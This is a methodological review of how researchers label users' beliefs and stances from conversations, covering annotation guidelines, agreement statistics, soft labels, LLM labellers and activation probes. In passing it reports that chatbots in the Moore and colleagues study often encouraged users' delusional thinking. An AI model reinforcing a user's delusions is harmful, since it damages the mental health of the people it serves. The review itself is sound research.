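Early work used news. *FactBank 1.0* (Sauri and Pustejovsky, 2009) annotated 208 news documents, totalling over 77,000 words and punctuation marks. Under the *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008), annotators find the words that introduce a source, such as "said", identify the source, and then record how factual each event is according to that source. The labels cover events the source treats as certain, probable or possible, each in a positive and a negative form, and cases where the source takes no position. If a newspaper reports that a landlords' association said a cap had cut supply, the association is certain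 and the newspaper is uncommitted. *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) reports that two annotators labelled each event and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was easier because the annotators were told to set aside their own knowledge of the events and because reporters name their sources, which chat users rarely do as carefully.

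Agreement was much lower in *The CommitmentBank* (2019), where de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser used harder sentences. They collected 1,200 passages from news, fiction and telephone conversations, each ending with a claim inside a question, a conditional, a negation or a statement of possibility. At least eight people rated how certain the speaker was of the claim, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true). In about two thirds of the 982 passages they analysed, some annotators thought the speaker was committed to the claim and others did not. Jiang and de Marneffe calculated a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.53 for all 1,200 passages. It rose to 0.74 when they kept only the 556 of the 1,200 on which at least 80% of annotators chose the same broad answer.

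One of the disputed passages resembles the end of the rent-control chat. A caller hears that a man's muscle turned to fat when he stopped taking steroids and working out, and replies, "Really. Ugh. I didn't know it did that." Of 12 annotators, five thought the caller was uncertain whether this was true, four thought the caller leaned towards believing it, and three thought the caller leaned towards disbelieving it.

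The ratings also undermine simple rules about wording. Grammarians class "know" as a verb that signals the speaker takes the claim after it for granted, and everyone gave "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" the maximum rating. But "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25, because the speaker was challenging the claim. Whether a verb belonged to that class explained about as much of the variation in ratings (0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1) as whether its subject was "I", "you" or somebody else (0.124). The identity of the verb explained more, but still only 0.228.

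For some passages, de Marneffe and colleagues also asked annotators to rate the claim after reading only the sentences before the one that contained it. These ratings hardly predicted the ratings of the full passage (0.036). This suggests annotators were responding to the speaker's words and not just to how plausible the claim already seemed, although most of the preceding sentences gave no indication of whether the claim was true.

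The closest of these projects to belief labelling is Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), *Finding Common Ground*. They annotated telephone calls between close friends or relatives, and recorded what each speaker believed about every event mentioned:

- CT+: certainly believes it
- CT−: certainly believes it is false
- PS: possibly believes it
- NB: expresses no belief about it

Separate labels recorded the common ground, which is what the speakers think they both believe. An event could be newly accepted by both (JA), already shared (IN) or rejected (RT). When one caller asked, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?", annotators marked the asker as possibly believing it. They then read ahead to the other caller's answer, "No. Not really", and marked that caller as having disbelieved it all along. The asker's label changed to CT− only after the answer. Under this scheme,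 the rent-control user's opening question would probably get PS, which covers everything from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

As a group, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 across the belief and common-ground labels. About 81% of the belief labels were CT+, which is plausible when friends tell each other about their lives. An annotator who applied the same default to chats with an assistant would label a lot of homework text as the user's firm beliefs. Markowska and colleagues advise against using the procedure for important decisions about people's beliefs, because it reflects their assumptions about how speakers update their common ground.

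### What systems achieve on these tasks

The systems that Jiang and de Marneffe tested in 2019 performed poorly on the CommitmentBank. The best system's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the average human ratings on the full set, compared with 0.86 for the best system on FactBank. The two systems examined in detail were worst at recognizing speakers who took no position, with F-scores of 0 and 11 out of 100.

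Markowska and colleagues trained small language models on three calls and tested them on a fourth. The highest accuracy was about 82%, but always answering CT+ would have scored about 80%. The best F-score for NB was 20, though the test call had only eight NB labels. Of 92 errors by one model, 38 involved claims embedded under words such as "hope" or "say", 21 involved questions, and 12 involved jokes, sarcasm or hypotheticals.

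Newer models are far better at reading a stance from a message. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used gpt-5-mini to place messages from online discussions on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree", and it matched human labels about 90% of the time. Two people labelling a separate sample of 400 messages reached a kappa of 0.81. The 90% may be slightly too high, because the researchers adjusted the model's instructions on the same sample they used to check it. The scale also has no option for "takes no position", and the researchers screened out irrelevant and incoherent messages separately, so the figure doesn't show how well the model recognizes an on-topic message that reveals nothing about its author's view.

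### Why sincere words can still mislead

Even a perfect reading of commitment would not reveal everything people believe, because they say only some of what they think. A tenant who believes that rent control shrinks the housing supply and prevents evictions may mention only evictions when asking for help with a rent increase. The tenant is sincere, but an annotator who treats the unmentioned belief about supply as disbelief will be wrong.

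Some people hide a view because it is unpopular. Suppose 30 of 100 users hold the unpopular view on some question, and 10 of those 30 voice the popular one when the subject comes up. Then 80 users voice the popular view, and 10 of them (12.5%) don't hold it. All 20 who voice the unpopular view hold it. A statement likely to meet with disapproval is therefore better evidence of what the speaker believes than one likely to win approval, provided the speaker isn't trying to provoke or to please a different audience.

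It is unclear how strong this pressure is with a chatbot. As with a questionnaire filled in alone, nobody is watching, which should make it easier to be candid. But the assistant replies as a person might, often with praise or a correction, and users may suspect that a company keeps the chat. Any of these factors could matter more for a view people are ashamed of than for a technical claim about housing.

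Speakers adjust to their audience even when they have nothing to hide. One participant in Chuang and colleagues' discussions had privately answered "probably agree" to a statement of satisfaction with the American political system. The participant wrote to a partner who disagreed that the government was "not that perfect but at least it's trying", then wrote "I second your point" to the next partner, who was wholly satisfied, and praised spending on scholarships and health care. Both messages fit "probably agree", but an annotator who saw only one conversation would probably misjudge how firmly the participant held the view.

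Another participant had answered "certainly disagree" to the claim that news organizations report well on government leaders. When a partner proposed supporting local news, this person replied, "I support my local public news outlets." The participant was going along with a narrower point, although the message on its own sounds favourable to news organizations. In the next public post, the participant wrote that news organizations had failed and become propaganda machines. A user who tells an assistant "good point" may also be accepting one step of an argument while rejecting its conclusion.

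Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that researchers should infer the stance of a user, not just of a message, and suggest also using language models to estimate the user's personality and moral values. This may improve predictions on average, but it helps little with the participant who went along with the point about local news, because it replaces what that person said with what similar people tend to think.

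### Private answers beside public messages

Researchers need both public messages and private opinions from the same people to see how far the two differ. Chuang and colleagues collected both from 2,788 people in the United States, in groups of four, on 107 topics. Each participant privately rated a statement on the six-point scale and explained the rating. In each of three rounds, participants wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated the statement again.

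Private ratings converged about as much as public posts, which suggests that people were not giving way in public while holding firm in private. In one set of groups, the standard deviation of opinion within a group fell by 0.085 points in the posts and by 0.096 points in the private ratings. In a subset of 39 groups, the average private rating moved by 0.36 points and the average post by 0.24. Timing may explain part of that difference, because participants wrote their third post before the last chat and gave their final rating after it.

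Chuang and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each person moves part of the way towards their first partner in every round:

next post = 0.857 × own current post + 0.143 × partner's current post

The weight on a person's own previous position was 0.924 for private opinions, so people appear to shift more per round in public. But the model updates private opinions three times and posts only twice, so the final difference is small. By the end, people keep about three quarters of their starting position in public and about four fifths in private.

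Some of the apparent influence is probably noise. In groups that discussed seven mostly factual claims, such as whether regular fasting improves health, the change in a person's position correlated with the initial gap between partner and person at 0.38 for posts and 0.41 for private ratings. The change is the person's last position minus their first, and the gap is the partner's position minus the person's first. Because both subtract the person's first position, any random error in it produces a positive correlation even if nobody influenced anybody.

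These results are mild evidence against widespread insincerity in this setting. The participants were anonymous, would never meet again and had no reason to fear each other, so they were under little pressure to hide their views. Group averages can also be similar even when individuals' posts differ greatly from their private ratings. If one person's posts are two points above their private rating and another's are two points below, the averages match but both labels are wrong. Annotators would need the correlation between people's posts and their own private ratings, which anyone could calculate from the published data.

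### Whether unprompted talk is better evidence than a survey answer

There is a reasonable case for trusting conversation over survey answers. A survey question can create an opinion the person didn't have before, and the order of questions can change the answer, as it did in the survey about communist reporters. Someone who brings up rent control unasked has at least thought about it. Converse's respondents gave more consistent answers on subjects they had raised themselves.

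This is a good argument about whether a person has a view, but a weaker one about what the view is. Little in a chat is unprompted after the opening message, because the user is replying to an assistant that has chosen what to mention. The participant who endorsed local news was replying in the same way. Even the opening message is usually written to get a task done. The words people volunteer may also match the proposition poorly, as "makes housing scarcer" does, whereas a survey question can state it exactly.

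Unprompted talk also comes from an unusual set of people. Chuang and colleagues cite a large sample from Reddit, a discussion site, in which the most active 1% of users wrote 25% of the comments and the most active 10% wrote 68%. People who only read left no trace of their beliefs, and on Twitter people rarely post while undecided. The same selection affects evidence of persuasion. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The person who started the discussion can mark a reply that changed their view, but there is no record of whether anyone else in the thread changed theirs.

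Researchers could test the argument by privately asking users, twice, about claims the users volunteered in a chat and similar claims they never mentioned. If volunteering a claim is a sign of a settled belief, answers about the volunteered claims should change less between the two times. If what users say in a chat also shows what they believe, those answers should agree with the chat even when the question is worded differently.

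## Labelling by human annotators, and what their agreement shows

The specification for the rent-control chat defines the belief to label, the scale, and the moments to label. Annotators also need rules for utterances that are hard to label, such as homework requests and polite thanks, and researchers collect those rules in a codebook. Annotators who share a good codebook tend to agree, and many studies offer that agreement as their main evidence that the labels are sound. Agreement is good evidence that annotators can apply the rules consistently, but much weaker evidence that the labels match what the user believes.

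### Writing the codebook

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged. The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote a codebook based on themes they noticed in the logs and on clinical questionnaires. They began with 53 codes, each a yes-or-no label for a single message, and cut them to 28. Each code has a description and up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons why the examples do or don't fit.

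The code closest to a belief label covers user messages that demonstrate delusional thinking. The user must explicitly endorse something impossible or extremely implausible, and must appear to mean it. Annotators exclude fiction, jokes, hypotheticals, reports of other people's delusions and documents addressed to somebody else. They also exclude common beliefs that may be false, such as astrology. These exclusions make up most of the description, which is sensible because they cover the text an annotator could most easily mistake for a belief. A codebook for beliefs about rent control could borrow several of them and add others, such as not counting thanks as agreement unless the user restates the claim.

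Detailed rules can greatly increase agreement between annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group of annotators said whether they personally found posts hateful, while another received detailed guidelines and said whether the same posts met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was 74% in the first group (kappa 0.20) and 94% in the second (kappa 0.78). A control group given little such instruction had a kappa of 0.15.

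*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds the useful practice of having annotators record the guideline they relied on for each item. Two annotators might disagree about the rent-control user's opening question because one applied a rule about leading questions and the other applied a rule about coursework. From their records, the researcher would know to state in the codebook which rule takes priority.

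### From pilot to final label

Annotators need enough context to recognize a message's purpose. Moore and colleagues showed theirs the target message and the three before it, which keeps the work manageable. But one of their participants began by having the chatbot write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. Similar lines could be storytelling in the early chats and sincere in the later ones, and the three previous messages might not show which. Showing annotators the whole conversation, as in the rent-control specification, is safer for belief labels.

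Researchers should hide some things from annotators, though, including cues to the user's politics. For *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) showed political statements to 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some statements took a clear position, such as that immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as that many immigrants are crossing the border. Participants saw either a party's name or "X" as the speaker. They mostly read a position into the vague statements, except the one about the border when the speaker was "X". In an exploratory analysis, vagueness lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name and by about 30 when they didn't.

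The codebook should also separate what the user stated from what the annotator inferred. For the rent-control user's opening belief, an annotator would enter "stated: nothing" and "inferred: 40% or above". Researchers can then drop the inferred labels if they prove poor. Moore and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on whether users said they felt isolated (a kappa of 0.93), less on whether they showed delusional thinking (0.53), and least on whether they implied that the chatbot was sentient (0.34). Each figure comes from only 20 messages, but it makes sense that people agree more about explicit statements than about implications.

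A label is hard to check when its explanation mixes what the person said with what the annotator guessed. For *AlignSurvey*, a test of how well language models can reproduce social surveys, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had experts label attitudes in Chinese interviews and explain each label in writing. In one published explanation, the annotator reports that an interviewee thought public services had improved somewhat and knew little about education and health care, then suggests that this may be because the interviewee has no children and the elderly relatives are in good health. The interviewee's remarks are evidence of an attitude, but the suggested reason is the annotator's guess about people in that situation.

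Annotators should also rate their confidence in each label. This differs from the user's confidence in the claim, because an annotator can be sure that a user is undecided. Confidence ratings are useful only if annotators are more accurate when they are more confident. Researchers can test this where they have the users' own answers, as Joseph and colleagues had for their Twitter users.

A "cannot tell" option keeps annotators from having to guess. Van der Velden and colleagues offered both "no stance" and "don't know", so that participants could distinguish a statement without a position from one they couldn't interpret. Lin and colleagues allowed only positive, neutral and negative, which is more defensible in an interview, where somebody has asked about the topic, than in a chat, where the user may never mention it. But a tired annotator can choose "cannot tell" to save effort. Researchers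 can catch this by including some messages with obvious answers.

Before the main round, several people should label a small batch, compare their answers and revise the codebook. Moore and colleagues did this three times. They also compared their labels with a language model's and changed the codebook where the two disagreed. Comparing labels is a good way to find unclear wording, but revising the codebook to resolve disagreements can shift a definition towards whatever is easiest to agree on. Researchers should therefore measure final agreement on messages they did not use to revise the codebook.

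In that final round, annotators should work without seeing one another's labels, because otherwise they will sometimes agree only by deferring to each other. Lin and colleagues did this with three annotators per interview segment. They kept any label that two annotators agreed on, and when all three differed, a senior expert decided after reading the transcript and the annotators' written reasons. Researchers should calculate agreement from the original labels, since people who have settled their differences by discussion will agree whether or not the codebook was clear.

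### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who hand out labels at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of messages on which two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do.

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 messages about whether the user expresses a certain belief. Kappa depends on how often they say yes:

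| | Each marks 10% positive | Each marks 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82 | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44 | (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80 |

When positives are rare, the two annotators can agree on most messages by both marking them negative. They agree on only 5 of the 10 messages that at least one of them marks positive, compared with 45 of 50 when positives are common. If the aim is to find the few users who hold an unusual belief, the lower kappa is a fairer measure of agreement than the 90%.

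Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators per message, who need not be the same people for every message. Each message's score is the share of annotator pairs who agree, so a two-to-one split scores one third. The scores are averaged and then corrected for the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated from how often the annotators as a group used each label. Moore and colleagues needed this measure because seven people shared the work and three of them read each message.

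Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works even when the number of annotators varies between messages. It can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, which suits the five confidence bands in the rent-control specification, where confusing 60–80% with 80–100% is a smaller error than confusing it with 0–20%.

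All these statistics can give odd results when a label is very rare. Moore and colleagues had three annotators check 20 messages for a code that marks chatbot messages explaining away contrary evidence. All three said no to 16 of the messages, and only one annotator said yes to each of the other four. Fleiss' kappa was −0.07, slightly worse than chance, although most pairs of answers matched. No two annotators said yes to the same message, so the check gave no evidence that they could agree on when the code applies. It is therefore best to report the counts beside the kappa.

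### What 560 checked messages show

Moore and colleagues couldn't read all 391,562 messages closely, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes. The model scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, and scores above a cut-off counted as positive. To check the results, the researchers sampled ten random messages and ten that the model had marked positive for each of the 28 codes, or 560 messages in all. Fleiss' kappa among the human annotators was 0.613. Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.566, and the model matched the majority on 77.9% of messages.

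These overall figures depend heavily on how the researchers drew the sample, as the two halves show.

| | Random half | Half drawn from model positives | All 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority says yes | 25 | 166 | 191 |
| Model says yes | 49 | 250 | 299 |
| Model matches human majority | 87.1% | 68.6% | 77.9% |
| Model positives that humans upheld | 38.8% | 65.6% | 61.2% |
| Human positives that the model found | 76.0% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
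| Kappa, model and human majority | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.566 |
| Kappa among humans | 0.555 | 0.444 | 0.613 |

(In the half drawn from model positives, 30 of the 280 messages fell below the cut-off that the researchers finally used.)

Sampling this way made sense because the model found suicidal thoughts in only 81 messages in the entire collection, so ten random messages would almost certainly have contained none. But adding messages that the model had flagged makes it appear to miss fewer positives than it does, because those messages include few that it overlooked. The model found 95.8% of the messages that annotators labelled positive in the whole sample, but only 19 of 25 (76%) in the random half.

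Kappa is also higher for the full sample than for either half. Both the humans and the model labelled most of the random messages negative and most of the others positive, so combining the halves adds an easy distinction that neither half contains alone. The random half is the better guide to how the model would perform on ordinary logs. In that half, labelling every message negative would have matched the humans on 91% of messages, compared with the model's 87%, while finding no positives at all, so accuracy means little when positives are rare. The model also labelled messages positive about twice as often as the humans did, which would inflate any estimate of how common these messages are. Researchers can keep the extra positives and still get realistic figures by weighting each checked message by the number of messages it represents.

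The kappas of 0.613 and 0.566 are also not directly comparable. The 0.613 measures agreement among individual annotators, while the 0.566 measures the model's agreement with the majority label of three annotators. Majority labels contain fewer mistakes than any one person's, so a model as good as a typical annotator should agree with the majority more than the annotators agree with one another. This model agreed less. All the annotators were members of the research team who knew the codebook well, so outsiders might find the codes harder to apply.

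For delusional thinking, the three human annotators all agreed on 13 of the 20 messages. The model matched the majority on 14, with a kappa of 0.40. This agreement seems too low to justify a conclusion about any one message. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

They followed that advice for the most sensitive codes. Two of them read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 suicidal-thought labels (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent-thought labels (62%), even though the model marked a message positive only at a score of nine or higher. The 560-message check hadn't shown this difference, since people had upheld eight of the model's ten positives for each code. The two reviewers knew that the model had flagged every message they read, which may have inclined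 them to agree, and they couldn't find messages that the model had missed.

### Agreement on attitudes in interviews

Lin and colleagues' labels come from interviews about "common prosperity", a Chinese policy goal of spreading wealth more evenly. Three social-science researchers labelled the attitude in each of 644 segments, although the main text mentions six experts and the appendix on reliability describes three and a senior arbiter. Pairs of annotators agreed on 79% to 85% of segments, with Cohen's kappas from 0.63 to 0.71. For all three annotators, Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74. The remaining disagreements mostly involved sarcasm, ambivalence or specialist jargon.

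On complete data with unordered labels, Fleiss' kappa and alpha would be almost identical in a sample this large. The gap suggests that Lin and colleagues calculated alpha on an ordered scale, where mistaking positive for neutral is a smaller error than mistaking it for negative. If so, alpha is higher (0.74) because most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, not because the annotators agreed more often than the kappa of 0.67 implies.

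The higher agreement on attitudes (0.67, compared with Moore and colleagues' 0.613 on signs of delusion) doesn't show that attitudes are easier to label, because the studies differ in the number of categories, how common each category was and how the researchers chose the text. In the attitude study, an interviewer had also asked people about the subject, so most segments contained something relevant, whereas many chat messages contain nothing relevant.

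Lin and colleagues note that their figures pass the usual minimums of 0.60 for kappa and 0.67 for alpha. Those minimums are conventions, and a sensible threshold depends on whether the labels will describe a group or a single user. More importantly, the reliability check compares annotators only with one another, so it doesn't test whether the interviewees would have described their own attitudes the same way.

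### How annotators can agree and still be wrong

High agreement shows only that the annotators' individual errors (eₙ in the first section's algebra) are small. They can still share an error, d, which may come from the codebook, common stereotypes or a common political outlook.

A codebook can produce agreement by settling a question arbitrarily. Moore and colleagues' code for romantic interest in the chatbot includes role-play, so annotators who follow it should all mark a love scene that a user writes with the chatbot. That is reasonable for a study of what the messages contain. But an analyst who treats the label as a sign that the user loves the chatbot will be wrong about people who were only role-playing, however well the annotators agree. In the hate-speech experiment, the guidelines raised kappa to 0.78 by getting annotators to apply one specified view. The annotators' own opinions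 about which posts are hateful may not have changed.

Shared stereotypes can lead annotators to the same label without any written rule. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined how human experts and language models judge the ideology of news articles. For all of them, sentiment towards Democratic politicians or health care shifted the judgement to the left, and sentiment towards Donald Trump or the Republican Party shifted it to the right. The paper attributes this to a shared prior about which topics are partisan and in which direction. Judgements based on this prior will often be right, but everyone who relies on it will mislabel the same people, such as a conservative who likes a particular health policy. Annotators of the rent-control chat might likewise assume that anyone who worries about evictions must doubt that the policy shrinks supply.

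Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, studied how annotators' own politics affect their labels. They paired Reddit posts that mentioned the same person, group or place, and asked American crowd workers which post was more likely to come from a left-leaning or right-leaning author. The workers then reported their own ideology. Among the 158 workers they kept, alpha was 0.39 on 630 ordinary pairs and 0.73 on a set of easier pairs. Agreement was higher on the easier pairs partly because the posts expressed more extreme views and partly because the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than a quarter of those pairs wrong.

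Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators gave different majority answers more often than any other groups compared. The differences were concentrated on prominent partisan targets such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Party. Annotators were also less likely to attribute an abusive post to someone on their own side. For example, a right-leaning annotator was less likely than a left-leaning one to think that someone right-leaning had written an abusive post about Biden. If all the annotators had leaned the same way, they might have agreed more while all making the same mistake.

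However, politics left much of the disagreement unexplained. Alpha was 0.43 among left-leaning annotators, 0.37 among right-leaning ones and 0.33 among those in the centre, so people with similar views hardly agreed more than the mixed crowd did. Agreement was also slightly lower among people who seldom followed political news or didn't use Reddit. The study can't show which side read the posts more accurately, because Shen and Rosé inferred the posters' politics from the forums they posted in rather than asking them.

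Other studies found weaker effects. In van der Velden and colleagues' experiment, the ideological distance between a participant and a party had practically no effect on whether the participant identified the party's position correctly. For vague statements, the effects were small and inconsistent between the two countries. *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025) found that people's placements of political opinions on a left–right scale were noisy but largely consistent across observers, whatever they learned about the speaker's identity. An annotator's politics probably matters most when the text is vague or abusive, or when the target is a well-known partisan figure. It should matter little for a plain statement that rent control cuts supply. But consistency among observers could reflect shared stereotypes as well as accurate reading.

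The make-up of the annotator pool determines which outlook wins a majority vote. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that, of the 398 people who labelled one dataset of opinions about global warming, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. If researchers drew three annotators at random from such a pool, Democrats would form a majority about 44% of the time and Republicans about 12%. Asking annotators about their own views takes little effort and lets researchers test whether the labels depend on who gave them. For the rent-control chat, the most useful question to ask annotators is whether they themselves think rent control reduces supply.

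### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some disagreement between annotators is an accurate response to ambiguous text. Van der Velden and colleagues call it valid disagreement when a statement has more than one reasonable reading. If ten careful annotators split evenly over whether "OK, that makes sense, thanks" shows a change of mind, they have correctly found that the message can be read either way. A majority vote discards that finding, because a label chosen by six of ten annotators looks the same in the dataset as one chosen by all ten.

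Researchers can keep the whole distribution of labels, often called a soft label, instead of only the majority label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this is also the natural way to train a classifier, because classifiers already produce probabilities. If 60% of annotators say yes, the classifier should learn to output 0.6, which it can't do if researchers have rounded every such case up to 1. Keeping each annotator's labels is better still, because other researchers can then recalculate agreement or compare groups of annotators. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that few datasets have released these individual labels.

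Discarding disputed items is a poor substitute. When Shen and Rosé kept only the 459 pairs on which at least 75% of annotators agreed, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.62. A language model still reproduced the annotators' choices less accurately than the labels based on the writers' forums, with F-scores of about 59 and 70 respectively. The model's training on posts from those forums may have favoured the forum-based labels, but the result still suggests that annotators who agreed were drawing on something besides the text.

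Soft labels also have drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that classifiers trained on soft labels matched annotators better on disputed comments but worse on unanimous ones. These classifiers also marked more comments as disputed than the annotators had. Asking language models to predict the annotators' vote count, or to imitate individual annotators, didn't consistently work better than asking for a single label.

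The case for soft labels is also different for beliefs than for offensiveness or sexism. Whether a comment is offensive depends at least partly on how people react to it, so the spread of reactions is part of what the researcher wants to measure. But the rent-control user's belief doesn't depend on annotators' reactions. If seven of ten annotators say the user believes rent control shrinks supply, the 70% is the share of annotators who chose that label, not the user's degree of confidence. It equals the probability that the user holds the belief only if 70% of users who receive that share of votes hold it. Researchers can test that only by asking such users what they believe.

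The share of annotators who say yes is also imprecise when there are few annotators. If 70% of all possible annotators would say yes to a message, three chosen at random will be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). Unanimity among three annotators is therefore weak evidence that a message is clear.

Averages can also hide disagreement between annotators. Suppose ten people estimate the rent-control user's confidence after the last message. If all ten choose 40–60%, they agree that the user seems undecided. If five choose 0–20% and five choose 80–100%, the average is the same, but nobody thinks the user is undecided.

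## Labelling by language models, and separating reading from guessing

Language models can label far more chats than people can read, but they have also learned what different kinds of people tend to believe. A model labelling whether the rent-control user thinks the policy shrinks supply could rely on the user's words, or on how common that belief is among people who write like this user. Either method may produce the right label, but only the first uses evidence about what this particular user believes.

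### Classifiers, prompts and probes

Researchers build a trained stance classifier by collecting texts about a target, having people label them, and fitting a program that predicts the labels from the words. Pangtey and colleagues call this the most widely used approach. A classifier needs new labelled examples for each target, and it can learn any pattern that happened to separate the labels in its training texts. If opponents of rent control wrote most of the training texts that mention landlords, the classifier will be more likely to label any new text containing the word "landlord" as "against".

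An analyst could give a language model the rent-control specification almost unchanged, and the model can return a category, a rating or a probability. Small changes in the phrasing or format of an instruction can noticeably alter the output, so the analyst should try several wordings and report how much the labels change. The instruction should allow "no evidence" as an answer, as it should for human annotators.

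A model's own confidence ratings can help identify its better labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o infer from people's posts whether they were Republicans or Democrats, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its F-score was about 50 out of 100, no better than random guessing, for the texts with the lowest ratings, and above 80 for those with the highest. Across all single texts, GPT-4o scored 65 on arguments from a debating site and 62 on Reddit comments. The best of the trained classifiers in the comparison scored 61 and 58.

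A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For a yes-or-no label, a simple probe computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples labelled "yes" and close to 0 for examples labelled "no". A probe costs little to run if the model has already computed h, but researchers can use one only on models whose internals they can access.

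Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to show users what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable labelled chats, so they had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, an older adult. On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With 19 real users, accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. A probe for beliefs trained on synthetic conversations might lose as much accuracy on real ones.

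Probes can also respond to politeness rather than belief. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used about 100 synthetic examples per class to train a probe to detect whether one speaker has persuaded another. They applied it to conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The score from a second probe, for agreeableness, dropped when a listener asked a clarifying question. Such probes could easily classify "OK, that makes sense, thanks" as a change of mind. The persuasion probe was most accurate about halfway through, when people usually said whether they would donate, and less accurate when the closing pleasantries were included. Prompting the same language model gave a similar pattern, so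 the problem isn't limited to probes.

A probe shows what a model's activations encode about the user, which may be wrong. When Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards "low socioeconomic status", a chatbot that had suggested direct flights to Hawaii said there were none. In their user study, the chatbot treated one man as a woman and kept suggesting dresses. The probe's label matched the chatbot's assumption, even though it was wrong about the man. Probes are therefore useful for finding out what an assistant assumes about its users, but a developer who wants to know what users believe still has to compare the probe's labels with the users' own answers.

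### What a judge can score without reading

Psychologists used to test how well a judge understood others by having the judge predict several people's questionnaire answers and scoring how close the predictions were. In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed, in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, that such a score combines several kinds of accuracy, some of which require no insight into any individual.

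Let x be how confident user p is in claim i. It can be split into four parts:

x = m + aₚ + bᵢ + cₚᵢ

Here m is the average over all users and claims, aₚ is how far this user's average lies from m, and bᵢ is how far this claim's average lies from m. The last term, cₚᵢ, is whatever is particular to this user on this claim. If the judge's estimates are split in the same way, the mean squared error is the sum of four errors:

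- **elevation**, the error in m
- **differential elevation**, the error in the aₚ
- **stereotype accuracy**, the error in the bᵢ
- **differential accuracy**, the error in the cₚᵢ

Suppose two users have these levels of confidence:

| | Rent control cuts supply | Rent control prevents evictions |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 80% | 60% |
| User B | 40% | 80% |

A judge who always answers 50% has a mean squared error of 500, or 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 in the order above. A second judge has read nothing by either user but knows that confidence averages 60% for the first claim and 70% for the second. Giving those averages for both users halves the error to 250, or 0 + 25 + 0 + 225. The last component is still 225 because the second judge has learned nothing about how the users differ.

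The term "stereotype accuracy" is slightly misleading because it means knowing what people in general think, rather than what a social group thinks. Knowledge of groups improves differential accuracy instead. If landlords and tenants disagree about the first claim, a judge who knows only that user A is a landlord can predict part of cₚᵢ. To show that a model has read a chat, researchers therefore need to control for both what most people believe and what most people in the user's group believe.

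This check makes the 78% accuracy for Chen and colleagues' 19 users less impressive. All of them had a college education, 11 were women, and all or nearly all were in the probes' "adult" age band of 18 to 64. A program that labelled everyone an adult woman with a college education would have averaged about 86% on the three attributes. Writing that program would have required knowing who took part, but the comparison shows that 78% alone is weak evidence that the probes used the conversations. The rise in their accuracy as people typed more is better evidence.

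### How much a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a person's own words improve on such guesses. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life, work, health, money and politics. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, and did so again two weeks later.

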